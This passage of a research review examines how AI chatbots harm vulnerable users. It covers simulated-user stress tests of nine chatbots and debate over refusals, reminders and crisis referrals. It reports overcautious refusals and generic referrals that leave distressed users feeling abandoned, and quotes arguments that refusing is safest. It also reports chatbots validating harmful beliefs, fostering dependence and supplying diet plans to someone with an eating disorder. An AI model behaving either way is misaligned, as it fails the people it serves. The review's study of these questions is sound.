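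The researchers combined five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, OCD and insecure attachment) with six things a user might want from the chatbot:

- confirmation of a belief
- permission for, or help with, a risky action
- reassurance that makes it easier to avoid something
- a close, dependent relationship with the chatbot
- agreement that symptoms are nothing serious
- admiration for suffering or an extreme mental state

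A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, played the users described in 30 profiles, with instructions to steer the chatbot toward a safety failure while staying in character. It talked to each of nine chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta three times per profile, for a total of 810 conversations of at most ten turns each. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored each conversation from 1 to 10 on 13 dimensions of mental health risk. These included validation of harmful beliefs, encouragement of dependence, poor responses to self-harm and an overall score for concerning behavior.

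The chatbots showed the most concerning behavior with simulated users who had psychosis or mania, less with those who had depression or insecure attachment, and the least with those who had OCD. The effect of the user's aim depended on the vulnerability. For example, conversations with OCD users were generally safer, except when the user sought dependence or help with a risky action. The chatbots scored significantly lower for concerning behavior with simulated users who had the same six aims but were psychologically healthy.

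Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average score, 1.02, followed by GPT-5 with 3.02. Grok 4 had the highest. Except for Grok, newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company. Some chatbots were fairly consistent across users, while others, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did well with some profiles and badly with others.

In Weilnhammer and colleagues' study, the user profile mattered about as much as the chatbot. The choice of chatbot accounts for about 30% of the variation in concerning behavior, while the user's vulnerability accounts for 15%, the user's aim for 5%, and the particular pairing of the two for another 13%. The paper reports test statistics instead of shares of variation, so these figures are estimates. Every combination had three conversations, and in such a balanced design, each factor's F statistic multiplied by its degrees of freedom is proportional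 to the variation it accounts for.

Conversations with users who had mania or psychosis tended toward overt harm, while those with the other three groups tended toward dependence, avoidance and reassurance. Scores rose as conversations went on, most steeply for mania and psychosis.

A language model assigned the scores, so their reliability is open to question. In a validation study, 27 doctors rated 375 exchanges. Their ratings correlated with the model's at 0.49, compared with 0.41 between two doctors who rated the same exchange. The model therefore agreed with the doctors about as well as another doctor would, but the doctors did not agree closely with one another. Models also tend to score their own replies leniently, by 0.9 points on average. When the researchers retested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 as both the user and the judge, its score rose to 1.9, still well below GPT-5's score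 in the main test.

The simulated users were trying to provoke failures, so the results do not estimate how often such conversations occur in ordinary use, as the University of Oxford pointed out when it announced the study. The profiles are also textbook versions of each condition. One reviewer noted in the journal's *Peer Review File* that how a condition presents in real people varies with gender, ethnicity, education and much else.

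For the claim about context, the main limitation is that SIM-VAIL measures something else. It shows how a user's condition and aims, expressed through their messages, change what the chatbot replies. Chandra and colleagues claim that context changes what a given reply does to the person. Both effects contribute to the total risk in a context:

P(impact | context) = Σ P(behavior | context) × P(impact | behavior, context)

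The sum runs over all possible behaviors. SIM-VAIL provides evidence about the first factor, and Chandra et al.'s claim concerns the second. SIM-VAIL's scoring does include some judgment about the second factor, because validation counts as concerning only when, for example, it endorses a harmful belief. But this judgment is a clinical assumption in the scoring instructions, and there were no human reactions to confirm it.

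The same gap affects the word "loop". Another reviewer objected that the first draft had not shown that the chatbot and the user influenced each other, and suggested a quantitative measure of the user's behavior. In response, the researchers ran an experiment that replaced the first seriously concerning chatbot reply in a conversation with a safer one. The chatbot's replies over the next five turns were then less concerning, by about 0.4 points on a ten-point scale. This is useful evidence that early mistakes carry forward, although the effect is small. But the experiment scored only the chatbot's replies, and a language model still played the user.

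### The same reply for different users

*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025), a smaller study, comes closer to testing the original claim because it held the reply constant. It collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to general questions about health and money. Professionals in health care and finance wrote profiles of people with low, medium and high vulnerability. A language model, OpenAI's o3, rated the safety of each answer twice, once for a generic user and once for a person described in a profile.

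Without a user profile, the answers scored about 5 out of 7, or "safe". The same answers scored about 3, or "somewhat unsafe", for highly vulnerable people and 5 to 6 for people with low vulnerability. In a second experiment, the researchers added up to five facts about the user to the question so that the chatbots could adapt their answers, but this did not fully close the gap.

The direction of the result supports Chandra et al., but the judge was again a model, and Kempermann and colleagues did not formally validate its ratings against human ones. The study's design also partly determined the result, because the instructions for writing high-vulnerability profiles asked for several compounding risks, and a judge that reads about such risks will rate the same advice as more dangerous. The ratings covered financial and physical harm as well as psychological harm.

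Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, expanded 18 real cases of severe harm into 2,160 simulated scenarios and tested four models on them. They attribute 3.1% of the variation in whether replies helped or harmed to age, gender and income, and 96.1% to the model, the type of harm and the stage of the crisis. Type of harm and stage of crisis are user contexts in Chandra et al.'s sense, so the result fits their decision to list circumstances instead of groups. However, this result also concerns the quality of replies rather than their effect on people.

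### A direct test of the claim

A direct test needs real people, because a transcript can't show how a reply affected its reader. In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, Morrin (2026) points out that two users can write similar things while in very different mental states. Morrin recommends asking people after a conversation how certain they feel, how agitated they are and how strongly they want to continue, and then tracking their sleep and behavior.

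Two randomized trials already have some of the features needed to test how a user's context changes the effect of a chatbot's behavior. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) followed 981 people for four weeks and measured their loneliness and emotional dependence on the chatbot. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people either to chat with Replika or to play word games, and examined whether people who were lonely or had mental health problems were more affected. It measured loneliness on the first day, before participants knew their task, so the task could not have influenced the measurement. But people in free conversations receive different replies, and a comparison with word games tests the chatbot as a whole, not any one behavior.

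The missing study would vary the reply and the context separately. For example, researchers could recruit people who are currently anxious and people who are not, and have everyone ask a chatbot the same question. Half of each group, chosen at random, would get a refusal like Jane's, and the other half a helpful answer. Everyone would then rate their distress. The quantity of interest is

D = (R₁ − H₁) − (R₀ − H₀)

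where R and H are the average distress after the refusal and the helpful answer, and 1 and 0 stand for the anxious and non-anxious groups. Subtracting H removes the distress that anxious people would have reported anyway. If context changes the effect of a refusal, D differs from zero. To test whether context also changes the kind of impact, the researchers would repeat the calculation for trust, self-worth and feeling unsupported, and see whether the groups differ in which of these the refusal affects most.

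Researchers could assign some user contexts at random, for example by telling half the participants to expect an expert and the rest to expect a simple program. They can't assign trauma or poverty, so if people with and without those experiences respond differently, the cause could still be some other difference between them.

Such a study would have to be large. With four groups of equal size, the standard error of D is twice that of the refusal's overall effect, so detecting a difference as big as that effect takes four times as many people. The researchers could not feasibly test all 5,985 combinations this way and would have to choose a few that matter.

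Ethics would further limit which replies could be tested. A mild refusal followed by proper support is probably acceptable, but no one should give Leah's diet advice to people with eating disorders to test its effect. For severe harms, Morrin proposes that clinicians report suspected cases and that patients who consent donate their transcripts, ideally linked to their health records. This would connect what a chatbot wrote with what happened to the person afterwards, though it would not hold the reply constant.

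## The workshops and their design recommendations

While the survey was still running, Chandra and colleagues began workshops on how chatbots could avoid the harms that people were describing. The seven participants belonged to a long-standing advisory board on technology and mental health. All had lived experience of mental health problems and had been chosen for the board because they advocated for communities of several thousand people. Five were men, and only one participant was under 36, which made the group older than most survey participants. Five used chatbots several times a day. On average, they were mildly interested in using one for mental health support, rating their interest at 3.43 on a five-point scale.

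The workshop participants met online for three one-hour sessions between August and October 2024. In the first, they discussed people's bad experiences with chatbots, looked for impacts missing from existing taxonomies, and commented on draft lists from the survey. In the second, they reviewed a revised draft and paired behaviors with impacts to choose the most urgent combinations, such as a chatbot dismissing a user's concerns and worsening depression. In the third, they proposed remedies. Chandra and colleagues describe the workshops as validating the taxonomy, but the participants had helped to revise it, so their approval is not an independent check.

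### The story of Alex

For the third session, the team wrote a multi-path vignette, a story laid out as a flow chart that branches wherever the chatbot or the user could act differently. It draws on the pairs from the second session and the stories of John, Leah, Jane and Raj. The main character, Alex, is 30 and has anxiety and PTSD. One evening he feels particularly anxious and asks a chatbot for specific ways to cope.

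In two of the branches, the chatbot tells him not to worry because this is very common, and lists deep breathing, mindfulness and progressive relaxation. Alex feels brushed off. He explains how serious his situation is and asks for immediate help, and here the two branches split:

- The chatbot replies that it can't offer further assistance, suggests that he look online or consult another resource, and ends the conversation. Alex had expected more than he would get from a search engine, and he logs off feeling abandoned.
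- The chatbot recommends a therapist. Alex thinks therapy might help, but his insurance doesn't cover enough of it and he has little money to spare. He takes the advice to mean that his problems are too big to manage alone, and feels more hopeless. In a last attempt to find comfort, he phones a hotline.

Participants placed colored notes at the turning points of the chart. Red marked something the chatbot should never do, purple something it could do differently, and orange something the user could do differently.

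This format allows a cleaner comparison than the stories of John and Leah, because Alex is the same man in both branches and only the last reply differs. But the authors still decided how he would feel. The second ending is also more ambiguous than its label, "unwanted recommendation", suggests, because Alex ends up calling a person for help after the chatbot, responding to his distress, points him toward human help.

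### What the participants recommended

The paper groups the recommendations under three themes. They are the considered opinions of seven well-informed people, and the team did not build or test any of them.

The first theme is safer conversation. When a chatbot learns that someone has a mental health problem, it should first validate their feelings, then ask questions before offering solutions, as a clinician would. Once the person's goal is clear, it should explain what it can and cannot do and suggest alternatives. One participant, W1, felt that Alex "expects too much of the AI". Participants also thought reminding users that the chatbot is not human might help, especially when emotions run high. Finally, the chatbot should disengage safely, above all when someone wants medical advice.

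The second theme is redirection to better help. W2 wanted a model to discuss mental health only if it had been built specifically for that purpose and studied for a long time. For other chatbots, participants suggested automatic flags that detect sensitive situations and direct people to support they can use. Designers would have to consider cost, logistics and psychological barriers, and offer local services. Until professional help is available, a chatbot could help through reflective listening or "rubberducking", a programmers' term for working through a problem by explaining it aloud to a rubber duck.

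The third theme is guidance for users. They should say how a reply was unhelpful, and chatbots should advise them when to stop. W3 thought that someone upset by a chatbot should step away. Feedback doesn't always help, though. Alex explains what is wrong with the first reply, and the second is no better. Giving feedback also asks a lot of a person in distress. The participants seem to have recognized this, since they held that developers are responsible for safe use and that misuse is ultimately not the user's fault. W2 compared the user to a dog that is bitten by another dog at the park and isn't blamed for it.

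### Whether to refuse or engage

W2 also wanted filters to ensure chatbots "just don't engage" with requests for medical advice. This conflicts with the taxonomy, which lists denial of service as a harmful behavior, and with the stories of Jane and Alex, who both feel worse after a refusal or a referral.

One argument for refusing is that a bad answer can do harm, and a chatbot may give one because it can't examine anyone and often knows little of their history. P79, the participant with an eating disorder, would have been better off if the chatbot had refused to provide diet plans. A refusal also makes clear that the chatbot is the wrong place to get this kind of help.

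When a chatbot refuses to help, the user may have no therapist to turn to. Chandra and colleagues cite an estimate that nearly 70% of people worldwide have little or no access to mental health professionals, and 46.2% of their survey participants were moderately or highly interested in using chatbots for emotional support. Many described the chatbot as a safe space, and a refusal can confirm the shame that kept them from asking a person.

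To argue for caution, the authors report that 76.3% of the scenarios involved people seeking advice. Their appendix table gives 55.9%, perhaps because the two figures count different things. Neither figure shows that seeking advice is riskier than other uses, since the survey covered only harmful conversations.

Chandra and colleagues call the choice a dilemma and leave it to further research. Their recommendations imply a middle course, in which the chatbot declines to diagnose or prescribe but keeps talking to the person, asks what they need, and helps them find care they can afford. This would have helped Jane, who wanted ways to manage her cravings until she could see her therapist. A chatbot could have suggested some without diagnosing her or prescribing anything. A filter that blocked the whole topic of addiction would have given her the same refusal she gets in the story.

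The hard part is deciding what counts as medical advice. Suggesting a breathing exercise is probably acceptable and suggesting a change of dose is not, but many questions, such as whether a medication could be making someone anxious, fall in between.

### Later evidence on refusals

Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied this problem directly in *Beyond the Single Turn*. They surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. The paper cites the taxonomy for its evidence that "denial of service" can hurt vulnerable users, and Jina Suh worked on both papers.

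Survey participants rated examples of refusals on a seven-point scale from "extremely harmful" to "extremely helpful". The professionals' average was 4.07 and the users' was 3.64, both close to the neutral midpoint of 4. The examples came from news stories and Reddit posts, which mostly describe bad experiences, so a random selection of refusals might well have scored higher. Participants rated long-term effects (4.07) as better than short-term ones (3.49).

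The interviews help explain this. U2, who lived ten minutes from a hospital and crisis center, was angry and sad when ChatGPT told him to seek help, but later decided it had been right. U1 avoided 988, the US crisis line, because she feared losing her privacy and being visited by the police. When U5 mentioned that alcohol made him more tired as he got older, the chatbot told him to see a doctor, which he found infantilizing. The same kind of referral was useful to someone who could act on it but insulting or frightening to others, which is broadly consistent with the taxonomy.

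Most of the professionals still favored referral. One cited the principle of "do no harm" and argued that deferring to humans is safest because nobody can predict how a person in crisis will interpret a chatbot's reply. Another conceded that giving people only a crisis number can make them feel as if "the AI is hanging up on them", and suggested asking which of two crisis services the person would be more likely to use.

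Refusals also don't necessarily stop people from using AI for support. After ChatGPT refused to help, U6 switched to Gemini. W2's filter would therefore protect people only if most chatbots had it. Otherwise, it might lead them to switch to chatbots with fewer safeguards.

*Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) calls the distress "abrupt refusal secondary harm" and warns that it could raise the risk of physical harm. That is plausible for someone already in danger, but the interviews can't show how often it happens.

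Ajmani, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) come closest to the middle course in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*. Their team included Suh, Denae Ford and Ebele Okoli, who also co-wrote the taxonomy. They collected 53 accounts from people who had turned to AI in a mental health crisis, often because they couldn't reach a professional or feared burdening others. They also interviewed 16 experts, who considered human connection essential. They conclude that a chatbot should calm the immediate danger and make the person more ready to contact someone. This gives designers a clearer goal than refusing or answering, though it is still a proposal.

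### Reminders that a chatbot is not human

Some state laws now require reminders similar to those the workshop recommended. *Ask the expert* (Higley, 2026) reports that New York requires a companion chatbot to state, at intervals of no more than three hours, that it isn't human and has no human emotions. California passed a similar but narrower law in October 2025, focused on minors.

Work such as *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) supports the use of reminders. That paper found lower well-being among people who disclosed more to chatbots they used for companionship, and it recommends telling users explicitly that the chatbot is not a person, has no feelings and cannot replace human care. The finding is a correlation, so unhappy people may simply have more to disclose, and it doesn't show that a reminder would change anything.

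In a February 2026 opinion paper, summarized in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue against relying on reminders that a chatbot isn't human. They point out that people who form attachments to chatbots generally know this and become attached anyway. They also suggest that reminders could encourage people to confide in chatbots, since people do so partly because a machine won't judge them, and confiding strengthens attachment. Reminders may also make a lonely person feel lonelier if the chatbot is their only source of support. In the worst case, they fear, someone might want to die to join the chatbot in its own reality, a wish that appeared in the final message of a young person who died by suicide.

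The argument that reminders don't prevent attachment is stronger than the argument that they increase it. If users already know that the chatbot is a machine, another reminder should do little to make them confide more. The concern about distress is more convincing, because being reminded of a painful fact at a bad moment can hurt even someone who already knows it.

The two groups disagree about timing. The workshop participants thought reminders might be especially helpful when a user is in a heightened emotional state, while Laestadius and Campos-Castillo expect them to be less harmful in calmer conversations. Neither group tested its view. Until someone does, it seems safer to explain the chatbot's nature at the start and avoid interrupting a distressed person with a stock notice. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a paper on teenagers' overreliance on companion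 chatbots, suggests a gentler approach, in which the chatbot stays warm while being truthful about what it is.

The wording matters too, particularly for people with delusions about AI. Someone who believes that a chatbot is conscious can still agree that it isn't human. New York's statement about emotion comes closer to addressing that belief.

### Crisis referrals in law and in practice

Since January 2026, California has required companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. The requirement resembles the workshop's proposal to detect sensitive situations and redirect people, but it covers much less. Neither Jane nor Alex mentions suicide to the chatbot, so it would not apply to their conversations. Tang and colleagues worry that such laws encourage standard messages that protect companies legally but resemble the generic referrals their participants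 found dismissive.

For *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026), Nepal, Heo and colleagues ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies in September 2026. A simulated user expressed suicidal thoughts, turned down each referral up to ten times, and then changed the subject to medieval history.

Every chatbot recommended outside help in every conversation, nearly always in its first reply and with a specific resource such as a crisis line. They differed in how long they kept recommending it after refusals. Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94 of the ten refusals, while Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped after the first (an average of 0.01). In all five product lines where the researchers could compare two versions, the newer one stopped sooner.

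It isn't clear that stopping referrals sooner is worse, since several people in the interviews and the survey were upset by chatbots that kept repeating a hotline number. The Claude models rarely repeated the referral but asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply after a refusal, whereas Gemini 3.7 Flash asked about safety in only 0.7% of its replies once the subject had changed. A more worrying result is that the chatbots that stopped referring sooner more often presented themselves as the user's source of support (a rank correlation of −0.80 across the 17 chatbots). That could encourage the over-reliance that some workshop participants feared.

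The researchers used the models without the instructions and safety layers that consumer apps may add, and their simulated user never explained a refusal. The test also can't show which approach gets more people to seek help.

The workshop advised understanding what keeps people from getting care. Of 8,818 replies that urged the user to seek outside help, only 173 (2.0%) asked about such barriers. Asking Alex about them could have brought up his insurance before the chatbot recommended a therapist he couldn't afford.
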